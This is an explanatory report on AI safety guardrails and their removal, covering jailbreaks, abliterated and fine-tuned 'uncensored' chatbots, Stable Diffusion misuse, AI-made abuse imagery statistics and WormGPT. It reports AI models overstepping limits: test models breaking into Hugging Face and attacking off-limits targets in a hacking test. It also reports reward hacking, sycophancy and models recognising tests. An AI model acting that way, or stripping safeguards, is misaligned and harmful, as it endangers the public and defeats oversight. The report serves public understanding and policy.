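# Removed Safety Guardrails in AI Models and the Public Sense of Danger

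## What guardrails are and how they come off

Guardrails are the measures a company builds into an AI model, or puts around it, to prevent harmful output or actions. They include the training that teaches a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb instructions, the standing instructions it runs under, and the filters that check its inputs and outputs. Since 2022, users, researchers and the companies themselves have removed or loosened the guardrails on many models, and several of these episodes have shaped public fears about AI. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing with reduced guardrails had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

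People can blame such an event on the decision to remove the guardrails or on the models. Deciding between the two requires some knowledge of how guardrails work, because a chatbot has several kinds and different people control them.

### How a chatbot gets its guardrails

A chatbot begins as a large set of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections in an artificial neural network. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting "base model" has learned a good deal about chemistry, programming and fiction, but pretraining has not taught it to refuse requests.

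The only guardrail at this stage is the choice of training text. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses, for example, so that the model never learns what they contain. Filtering on this scale is expensive and error-prone, and a paper that helps a vaccine laboratory may also help someone who wants to do harm. But the protection is unusually durable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which removing harmful material before training was ten times more effective against later tampering than defences that developers added afterwards.

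Safety training comes next. People rate the model's answers, and further training shifts the weights towards the kind they preferred. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to withstand them. This stage teaches the model to refuse some requests, but it doesn't erase the model's knowledge. A model that declines to explain a poison usually still has whatever information about poisons was in its pretraining text. Human approval is also an imperfect guide to good behaviour, and models trained on it sometimes flatter and agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy.

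OpenAI publishes a rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, and acknowledges that they do not fully follow it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. Training lags behind changes to the rules and sometimes produces unintended behavior. It can never cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong answers in new situations.

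The finished model then receives a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before anything the user types. It may set a persona or tone, or forbid certain topics. Changing it means editing text, not retraining the model, so a company can alter a chatbot's manner in an afternoon. Because instructions can conflict, OpenAI ranks them. Its own rules come first, followed by those of the outside firms that build products on its models, which it calls "developers", and then the user's. Developers and users can't override a few of OpenAI's rules, but the rest are defaults that they can change. A user who asks for an insulting roast should get one, since the rule against abuse is a default, but a user who asks for help with a bomb should be refused. The model itself has to apply this ranking, so how well the scheme works depends on how well the model was trained to follow it.

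Classifiers do not depend on the main model's training in this way, so much of a product's safety can lie outside the model. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 described them as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and keep the main model from responding. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic offered the same underlying model to a small group of cyber defenders, under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version describes the same pairing.

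AI companies also set rules for what customers may not do, use people and software to look for violations, and close accounts that break the rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for a model with exceptional hacking ability, describes stricter refusals for accounts that the company considers risky. Anthropic decided to keep 30 days of traffic on its most capable models, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

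How well each layer works depends on where the model runs. People can reach a hosted model, such as ChatGPT, only through a company's servers. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. People usually alter them by fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their hosted models, under supervision.

| Guardrail | What it stops | Who can change it on a hosted model | What happens to it on a downloaded model |
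|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training text | The model's acquiring dangerous knowledge | The developer, by training again | It persists, though further training can put knowledge back |
| Safety training | Compliance with harmful requests, and some bad behaviour that nobody requested | The developer, and to a degree customers who buy fine-tuning | Anyone with the weights and some skill can weaken or undo it |
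| System prompt | Unwanted tone, topics and conduct in a particular product | The developer, or the firm that runs the product | Whoever runs the copy writes the prompt |
| Classifiers | Harmful requests and answers that safety training misses | The company that runs the servers | They are absent unless the new operator adds some |
| Usage rules and monitoring | Repeated or organised misuse | The company that runs the service | A licence may forbid misuse, but the developer cannot see it |

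If someone stole a copy of a hosted model's weights, the model would then belong in the right-hand column. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of such a theft up to December 2025.

### Four events that share a name

News reports speak of "removed guardrails" or a "jailbroken" AI for four quite different events.

A novelist who downloads a free model and finds that it will not write a torture scene can switch to an altered copy that a stranger has posted online. Enthusiasts call such a copy an uncensored model. It refuses little or nothing, and the change is permanent. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that removing a model's guardrails used to take time and deep expertise but had lately become much easier and more popular. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models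 could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. Hosting platforms can discourage casual users by deleting altered copies, but they cannot remove the copies already on people's own machines.

A company can also loosen the guardrails on its own product for every customer at once. OpenAI did this when it revised the Model Spec to let ChatGPT discuss controversial topics more freely while keeping its restrictions against concrete harm, as Maginative reported in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. Such changes are often routine, and there are decent reasons for them, since an overly tight guardrail can block a nurse's question about overdoses. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that its classifiers would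 catch some harmless requests and promised to narrow them. A company that loosens a hosted product can tighten it again, and it is clearly responsible for the change.

Developers also switch guardrails off for tests. Before a release, they want to know the worst a model could do, and refusals would hide some of its abilities. A tester might give biology questions to a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with all requests, and count the correct answers. OpenAI estimates a model's greatest hacking ability by testing it without the classifiers that guard its public products. Customers never use the unguarded version, and the safety of the test depends on how well the test environment contains the model.

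A jailbreak gets around a model's guardrails without removing them. For example, a chatbot might refuse to tell a student how to get into a classmate's account, then answer when the student presents the request as dialogue for a play. The guardrails stay in place for the next user. Once the developer learns of the trick, it can train the model to resist it, but people then find new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a single project gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers layer guardrails so that if a request gets past one, the next may still stop it, and attacks have become harder. However, a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers still got through about half the time when they had ten attempts.

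Because of these differences, a remedy for one case may not help in another. A better classifier helps against jailbreaks but does nothing about a copy running on somebody's laptop with its guardrails removed. Stricter rules for laboratories would make tests safer without changing the public product.

### Two explanations of the harm

According to the removal explanation, a harm happened because people removed or weakened a model's guardrails. With its guardrails on, the same model would have declined the request or been stopped by a filter. Responsibility therefore falls on whoever chose to remove or weaken them, and the remedies are fairly ordinary: companies should keep the guardrails on, limit who may lift them, and contain the models they test without them. OpenAI makes a similar argument about the Hugging Face break-in in *Path to Astra*, saying that, based on tests it ran afterwards,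 the guardrails on its public products would have prevented it. People who hold this view may still consider the models dangerous, but they think the known precautions work well enough when used.

The intrinsic explanation puts the cause in the system itself. It holds that we should worry about what a guardrail holds back, because every guardrail eventually fails. *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as saying that recent leading models show "far higher rates of misalignment than previous models". A misaligned model pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developers and users did not intend. A common form of misalignment is reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by gaming the test instead of doing the task. Misalignment can occur without anyone removing a guardrail. The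 *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent passed it by and went to the old spot, because it had learned to go there rather than to collect the coin.

"Intrinsic" conflates a model's abilities (what it can do) with its tendencies (what it does unasked), which the evidence often separates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on the same distinction when it says that dangerous abilities alone would not put an AI system beyond human control; the system would also need a "propensity to use" them against people's intentions.

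A chatbot that explains how to make a poison once its refusals are removed already had the ability to do so. A person supplied the intent, and removing the refusals let that person use the ability. The removal explanation is therefore correct, as is the ability half of the intrinsic explanation, and tendency hardly matters. Tendency matters far more when a chatbot urges an unhappy user towards self-harm. Any fluent model can write a cruel or reckless sentence, so an explanation has to show why this one did so when nobody had asked.

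More capable models do not necessarily misbehave more, and an OpenAI test offers some evidence of this. OpenAI gave two models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and planted off-limits targets there, to see whether the models would attack their surroundings instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. Neither model had its usual cyber safeguards, so their absence cannot explain the difference. The more likely cause is Astra's training, in which OpenAI put special weight on staying within authorised limits. Astra's result may overstate its restraint in real use, however, because models have become better at recognising tests.

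The two explanations can also both be true. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions "reduced safeguards" and "misaligned" actions in the same sentence.

These distinctions apply to seven cases between 2022 and 2026. The cases of image generators without their filters and open-weight chatbots without their refusals mostly concern ability, because a user asks for the harmful thing. So does the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, where the concern was what a jailbreak might enable. Tendency matters more in the retraining experiments that produced a hostile chatbot and in the lawsuits over ChatGPT and self-harm. Both matter in the cases of the OpenAI break-in and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The questions for each case are what people removed, who removed it, what harm followed, how the public and officials reacted, and what would probably have happened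 with the guardrails on. The last question is the hardest to answer, because the best evidence would be a second run of the same model under the same conditions with the guardrails in place, and only the company can arrange that for a hosted model.

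## Image generators whose safety filters were removed

Stable Diffusion is a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. The British start-up Stability AI released it in August 2022 as an open-weight model, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could run it at home. It came with a filter against sexual images, which users could switch off. People have since used Stable Diffusion and similar models to make sexual images of celebrities, acquaintances and children.

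### A filter outside the model

Stable Diffusion's filter was a classifier that checked each picture after the model made it. Stability AI announced in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that the classifier would be on by default and that its settings "can be readily adjusted". Unlike a hosted service's classifiers, it ran on the user's computer, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls disabling it trivial.

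The other protections were no stronger. The licence made users responsible for using the model lawfully and ethically, but Stability AI could hardly enforce this on their own computers. The company also did not report any tests of whether the model could make sexual images of real people. According to the French news site ActuIA, the model had leaked before its release, and people on the anonymous message board 4chan had used it to make nude images.

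At first, the misuse mostly targeted celebrities, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Within months, volunteers had released software that could adapt the model to a particular person from a few photographs, which put private people at risk too. Others fine-tuned copies on pornography and built simple interfaces for them. This work led to dozens of "nudify" apps, which need only an ordinary photograph of a clothed person to produce a fake nude. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found that 34 providers of fake intimate images drew more than 24 million visitors to their websites in September 2023.

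People share the altered models on the same sites that host harmless ones, chiefly Civitai and Hugging Face. In May 2025 Civitai banned models that imitate real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users responded by uploading more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, whose rules also prohibited them. Some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

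### Who is in the images, and which models made them

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a 4chan board where people ask strangers to make sexual fakes. They collected almost 50,000 image and video files posted between 27 January and 8 March 2026 and, using automatic detectors, identified 24,105 as AI-made and sexual. About 56% of those showed people who were not celebrities, compared with about 5% in earlier studies.

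Some of that difference arises because the researchers studied different sites. One earlier study examined a marketplace that accepted only celebrity targets, whereas 4chan users can request a fake of anyone whose photograph they have. The program that separated celebrities from other people also classified only 88 of 100 test images correctly. Even so, the requests on the board are good evidence that people now seek fakes of those they know.

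Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to identify the model most likely to have made each file. It attributed 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15% to Flux, another open-weight generator. It also attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These shares are estimates and exclude photographs in which someone had altered only the clothing, because the detector often classifies those as real.

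Deleting the models has had little effect. The researchers found links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual, nearly all on one archive site, which the researchers decline to name. Other platforms had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but people could still download them.

### Counts of child sexual abuse images

In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, published its first count of AI-made images, *‘Worst nightmares’ come true*. Its analysts examined one month of posts on a single dark web forum, which people reach with special software. The Decoder reported that they found 20,254 AI images, and that 12 analysts spent 87.5 hours assessing the 11,108 that were potentially criminal. They judged 2,978 to be illegal, of which 2,562 were realistic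 enough for UK law to treat them like photographs.

The annual figures were collected by a different method from the forum study's. They come from web pages that the public reports or that analysts find in their own searches, and one page may hold many images. The forum study therefore can't be combined with the annual figures to show a trend.

| Period | Source of the material | AI-made child sexual abuse imagery |
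|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | One dark-web forum | 2,978 illegal images |
| 2024 | Public reports and IWF searches | 7,063 realistic images and videos, including 13 videos |
| 2025 | Public reports and IWF searches | 8,029 realistic images and videos, including 3,443 videos |
| January to June 2026 | IWF assessments | 6,310 images |

The 2024 total comes from the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* and the 2025 total from its annual report, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The total rose by 14% between those years, but still images fell by about a third while videos went from almost none to thousands. The IWF suggests, based on its analysts' impressions rather than records, that some producers moved to video as open-weight video models became available. Still images have since increased again, with 40% more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according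 to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

These are counts of what the IWF found, and the amount in circulation could have changed at a different rate. The IWF says its totals depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. In 2024 its analysts recorded an image as AI-made only when its source or embedded data suggested it was, so they probably counted some convincing fakes as photographs. AI images made up only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

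American figures show a steeper rise, but they include written material, such as guides to grooming children, as well as images. Kamachee and colleagues note that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024.

The IWF does not break down its published totals by the model that made the images. It pointed to open-source generators in 2023, and its analysts saw offenders take up new open-weight video models in 2025, but neither observation shows what share of the images came from such models. The closest substitute is the 4chan study, which measured sexual fakes on one message board, not child abuse images.

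Synthetic images can harm real children. The IWF's first study found that offenders had trained models on photographs of abused children to make new pictures of the same children. Other children discover fakes of themselves. In the first half of 2026, Report Remove, a service that helps under-18s get sexual images taken down, received 420 reports from British children about images they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. According to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, ordinary editing software may have produced some of these fakes.

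### What the model learned from its training data

Switching off a filter only exposes abilities a model already has. Stable Diffusion could make sexual images because of the pictures in its training data. Stability AI trained the first versions, with little vetting, on LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that the collection contained child sexual abuse images. Kamachee and colleagues cite this finding as evidence that the developer's choice of data contributed to the later misuse.

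How much those particular images contributed is hard to establish, because a generator can combine things that it learned separately. A model trained on ordinary photographs of children and on adult pornography may be able to put the two together. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, was worried about that combination. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote to users in November 2022, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means pornography here.)

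For version 2.0, released that month, Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data. As with language models, filtering the training data is harder to undo than filtering the output.

Many users were angry, and Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology*, reported accusations of censorship. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for unrestricted models, and one of its moderators argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything. Mostaque replied that users were free to add sexual content by fine-tuning, and that no critic had given a good reason for a model to include both pornography and children.

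Some of the complaints were about quality. The filter had discarded many harmless pictures of people, which made good human figures harder to generate. A new component for interpreting text had also made the model worse at imitating celebrities and named artists. Within weeks Stability AI released version 2.1, writing in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), "We listened to our users." The new version's filter was looser but still removed adult content.

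The filtering seems to have worked, though how well is less clear. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for altered models with a sexual-content label and found 37,075 based on version 1, 186 based on version 2, and 19,015 based on SDXL, a successor released in July 2023. Stability AI published no details about sexual content in SDXL's training data, but the researchers infer that the company had resumed including it.

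Version 2's general unpopularity accounts for much of the fall. The ratios in the same study imply that altered models without sexual content also dropped, from about 76,000 for version 1 to about 900 for version 2. Sexual models fell further, from roughly one for every two nonsexual ones to one for every five. The filtering may also have caused part of the unpopularity.

Wan is a less encouraging example. Alibaba reported in one sentence, without details, that it had filtered inappropriate content from the training data, but Wan still became the leading model for sexual video. The filter may have been poor, or fine-tuning may have restored what the filter removed. Stability AI now combines the two kinds of protection. According to its *Stable Safety* page, it filters the training data of the versions it develops alone, and it checks requests and pictures on its hosted services, where users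 can't turn the checks off.

### Laws against the tools

British law already covered AI-generated child sexual abuse images. In February 2025 the government also introduced an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool that generates them, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). By October 2026 it was illegal to adapt or distribute a model designed for this purpose, and bdnews24.com reported a maximum prison term of five years. The government has also announced a ban on nudification tools and measures against manuals that teach offenders to misuse AI.

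An offence that covers models designed for abuse can be used to prosecute people who make and trade specialised copies, but it does much less about general-purpose generators that people use to make abuse images. The IWF therefore wants the law to require companies to test their models before release. UK law did not require this when the IWF published its 2025 annual report, though the government planned to let approved bodies, including the IWF, test whether models can produce abuse images.

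Some EU member states did not treat AI-made abuse images as illegal, and a directive that would criminalise making and sharing them across the EU was still under negotiation in March 2026.

Most adults in Britain support AI safety rules. The polling company Savanta surveyed 2,204 British adults online in March 2026 and weighted the answers to represent the population. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (IWF, 2026) reports that 82% said the government should regulate to make AI systems safe by design, and 78% said companies should have to test for harms before releasing a product. The IWF campaigns for both measures. It discusses "uncensored" AI in the announcement, but the poll results it reports concern AI systems in general, so they do not show whether people blame missing filters, the models or the offenders.

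### What a locked filter might have prevented

The closest comparison is DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released four months before Stable Diffusion. OpenAI kept it on its own servers, removed explicit images from the training data, checked requests and results, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got it to produce some explicit images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people. The two products differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the output filter, but the comparison does suggest that a company could offer a capable image generator in 2022 without this scale of abuse.

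The removal explanation partly fits this case, because many of these images would not exist if the filter had worked and users had been unable to turn it off. But Stability AI could not have locked the filter on a model that people run on their own machines. Its more important decision was to publish the weights of a model trained on sexual images, with the main technical protection outside the model. Keeping a generator on company servers does not reliably prevent such images either, since people later used Grok to make sexualised images.

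The model's tendencies hardly matter here, since users asked for the images. Switching off the original filter took no skill, and many later users didn't need to, because they used nudify apps or copies fine-tuned on pornography, which come already altered.

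## Open-weight chatbots with their refusals removed

Stable Diffusion's filter was a separate program that users could switch off, but safety training builds a chatbot's refusals into its weights, so removing them requires altering the model itself. In 2023 this took some expertise. By 2026 a beginner could do it in minutes, and a company in Palo Alto, California, was selling access to a large model after removing most of its refusals.

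### How removal became easy

In the spring of 2023, hobbyists began publishing chatbots that did not refuse requests. A prominent early one was WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, which the programmer Eric Hartford released that May. In a blog post, *Uncensored Models*, Hartford argued that software on a person's own computer should do what its owner asks, that novelists sometimes need characters who do terrible things, and that popular chatbots reflected American culture and politics. He thought people should start with an unrestricted model and add whatever restrictions they wanted. Hartford built his chatbot from a base model that had never learned to refuse, and he did not teach it to, so strictly speaking he had not removed a guardrail.

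Two studies in October 2023 showed that people could also undo the safety training of finished models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service. They gave the model several hundred harmful requests before and after, and had GPT-4 score the answers. The share of requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents. For the smallest chatbot in Meta's open-weight Llama 2 family, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with a hundred. Harmless training data also weakened the refusals, though much less, so a business that fine-tunes a chatbot for customer service could make it less safe without meaning to.

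For less than $200, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reduced the refusal rate of the largest Llama 2 chatbot, which normally refused most harmful requests, to about 1%. Its scores on two tests of general ability held steady. OpenAI could respond to such findings by screening the training examples that customers sent to its service, but Meta had no comparable option because people already had copies of Llama 2.

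Refusal rests on a small part of what a model has learned, so removing it takes few resources and leaves most of the model's ability intact. However, Hadley (2026), director of the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, notes in the article *Guardrails Under Test* that altered models can perform measurably worse than the originals and behave quite differently. Other retraining experiments have changed a model's whole character.

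A method that appeared in 2024, called abliteration (from "ablation" and "obliteration"), made removing refusals even easier, and in late 2025 a programmer released a free tool that automated it. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security firm 10a Labs (2026) measured the tool's effect on Hugging Face. People posted about 89 new uncensored chatbots a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it, while the number of people or groups making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

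According to the law firm Akerman, a *Financial Times* journalist used the tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Larger models cost more to modify. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing refusals from GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese model, at about $1,200, which is a lot for a curious teenager but very little for a company or a criminal gang.

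In *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, Orr (2026) reports that the security company Alice altered six models to remove their refusals, then gave each one 110 dangerous requests on subjects from phishing to chemical weapons. The altered models answered between 96% and 100% of the requests. One of them had refused every request before it was altered and answered every request afterward, which suggests that strong safety training offers little protection against this kind of alteration. Hadley tested two altered models that strangers had posted online, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism.

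However, a model that answers a question about nerve agents may answer it wrongly, and Alice, which sells AI safety services, reported only how often the models complied. Models labeled "uncensored" also do not always comply. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The label covers several methods and the work of many amateurs, so the quality probably varies considerably.

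### Copies and downloads

Researchers disagree about how many uncensored chatbots exist, mainly because they count different things. 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models posted on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and so run on ordinary computers. The US radio network NPR reported in May 2026, in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 for July, including models with other labels that mean much the same.

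*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 language models without proper guardrails, using a program that traced how models on Hugging Face descended from one another. The researchers tested 84 of them, and all 84 produced harmful content. But the count includes some models that never had guardrails. The most popular model in the count, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model from the French company Mistral. Its downloads show demand for a good free model, but they are weak evidence of demand for one without refusals.

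In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 1.73 million downloads for an uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B, a popular Alibaba model, and 7.52 million for the original. An uncensored copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much bigger model, had 27,100 downloads, compared with 117,000 for the original. In both cases, the uncensored copy had a little under a quarter as many downloads as the official one.

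These figures show that uncensored chatbots are no longer a fringe product, but not that a quarter of users want a model without refusals. Hugging Face doesn't say what period the figures cover, one person or automated system can download a model many times, and the two altered copies were on a list of models trending that week. Many people also get ordinary models from someone other than the developer. One compressed copy of the same DeepSeek model had 1.38 million downloads, more than ten times as many as DeepSeek's own page.

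Uncensored chatbots are hard to delete for the same reason that image generators were. According to 10a Labs, 61% of the makers of uncensored chatbots had published only one, while three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed copies. A platform could therefore reduce the supply more by acting against the few busiest copiers than by pursuing a thousand hobbyists. The second-busiest account, which had posted 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but other users still have and share versions of those models.

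Lin and colleagues say that uncensored models break Hugging Face's content policy and that the platform acts only when someone reports one. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker wrote that Hugging Face had removed a model marketed for cyberattacks but that many others remained.

### Abliteration, a company that sells access

Running a large model takes expensive hardware, so most people can't use the best uncensored ones at home. Companies have begun to remove that obstacle. Venice.ai, which sells access to many AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from a well-known hobbyist developer. 10a Labs found 73 copies of this version on Hugging Face.

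At the end of August 2026, Abliteration, a start-up named after the removal method, began selling access to an altered version of GLM-5.3. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model earlier that month. Customers use the altered version over the internet, as they would ChatGPT. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that Abliteration advertised it for "offensive cyber" work that other models refuse.

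A spokesperson for the company told Wright that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and can't make images or video. Its product page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, also advertises a filter that customers can configure to allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate particular requests. The filter may help an employer control what its staff do with the model, but it doesn't restrain a customer who intends harm, because the customer writes the rules.

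Abliteration runs the altered model on its servers, so it could in principle watch for misuse and close accounts, which nobody can do for a model on a private laptop. Hadley wants such companies to check on customers who run altered models at scale. But Abliteration advertises "zero retention by default", and without records of customers' requests it would struggle to investigate them afterwards.

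Abliteration.ai's customers have some understandable complaints about ordinary chatbots. Wright thinks the company is aiming at developers who find that mainstream guardrails, especially Anthropic's, block too much. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. Security work is particularly likely to trigger such refusals, because a tester hired to break into a bank's network needs the same techniques as a criminal hacker. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* quotes a co-founder, Devon, as saying that defenders need to "move as fast as possible" by modelling bad actors.

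Other legitimate users want harmful text as raw material. A company that trains a filter to catch phishing emails needs thousands of examples, which it can't get from a chatbot that refuses to write them. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that police might use an altered model to simulate terrorist attacks. Defenders do not always need an altered model, though. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an unmodified Chinese model, after the July break-in.

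The developer of the free removal tool told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable to ask, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". His point has some force where refusals have nothing to do with safety. Multiverse Computing (2026) released versions of two Chinese models and said it had removed restrictions on topics that journalists and researchers need to discuss while keeping refusals of harmful requests. If that is right, developers can remove at least some excessive refusals without removing the others.

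Critics of Abliteration have focused on how easy the company makes it to get a dangerous model. Wright reports that Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the launch a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in altered versions of other companies' models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found it alarming that American companies could sell dangerous capabilities without regulation. No federal policy required AI companies to include specific guardrails, and the government's voluntary safety checks exempted open-source models.

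Some months earlier, in April, researchers from Hunter's centre had demonstrated several uncensored models to members of the House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Republican, said it was frightening how easily people could get such software on "kind of the black market". But NPR pointed out that the models and the tools for making them are on two well-known public websites.

It is less clear how much Abliteration's changes added to the danger of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that simple tricks got past the original model's guardrails between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had already found that the safeguards on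 the previous version, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.

The unaltered model was also very capable. Vonk gives Anthropic's figures for a test in which models try to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier, succeeded in 56. For hacking, Z.ai's decision to publish such a capable model with weak guardrails probably mattered more than Abliteration's removal of the rest, which mainly made the model more convenient to use.

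### What harm is on record

There is little evidence of harm from uncensored chatbots, and NPR describes it as anecdotal: people on X who said they had used altered models to make pornography, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with one, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended the removal tool to someone planning scam calls. None of these people is known to have carried out an attack.

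Sexual role-play is much better documented. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, including Muah.AI, a companion service that reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. Much of this is legal adult entertainment, but they found that some of the role-play involved the sexual abuse of children. They also found 32 listings for uncensored models on three underground forums, where users were mainly interested in erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking.

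10a Labs looked instead at software published on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Of 1,643 applications that used uncensored chatbots, 37% were general chat programs and 16% were cybersecurity tools. The firm classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud or similar purposes. GPT-5 sorted the applications and nobody checked the results, so the figure is rough. Some of the malicious programs may also never have been used on a victim, because many GitHub projects have few or no users.

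Hadley reports that his organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which an AI system assisted, linked to more than 70 deaths. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools. He does not say how many involved altered models rather than ordinary ones, and an AI's involvement does not mean that the attack would have failed without it.

By early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. It does so a little, but a month is a short time to plan an attack, discover it and trace the software behind it. Tracing is also harder when a model runs on a criminal's own computer, because no company has logs to examine.

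### WormGPT and the attacks on ordinary chatbots

WormGPT, the most famous criminal chatbot, fell far short of its advertising. In July 2023 the email security firm SlashNext reported that someone was selling it on a hacking forum as a version of ChatGPT without limits. The seller had built it on GPT-J, a free model from 2021, and said he had trained it on material about malware. SlashNext's researcher asked it for an email that would pressure an employee into paying a fake invoice, and found the result persuasive. Such emails are a real danger to businesses, though a competent swindler can write them too.

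WormGPT was built on GPT-J, a base model with no refusals to remove, so, like Hartford's chatbot, it was not really a model whose guardrails had been removed. It was also less permissive than advertised. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in *Meet the Brains Behind the Malware-Friendly AI Chat Service 'WormGPT'* (2023) that the developer had begun adding restrictions. The service closed in August 2023.

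Other sellers then took over the WormGPT name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots that criminals were selling under that name. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The other sent customers' requests to Grok, a hosted chatbot from xAI that they could have used directly, along with instructions that got around Grok's guardrails.

This arrangement seems common. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study of 212 malicious AI services that identified only eight underlying models. The sellers offered little more than a brand name, and on the forums Lin and colleagues studied themselves, experienced users were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and its rival FraudGPT.

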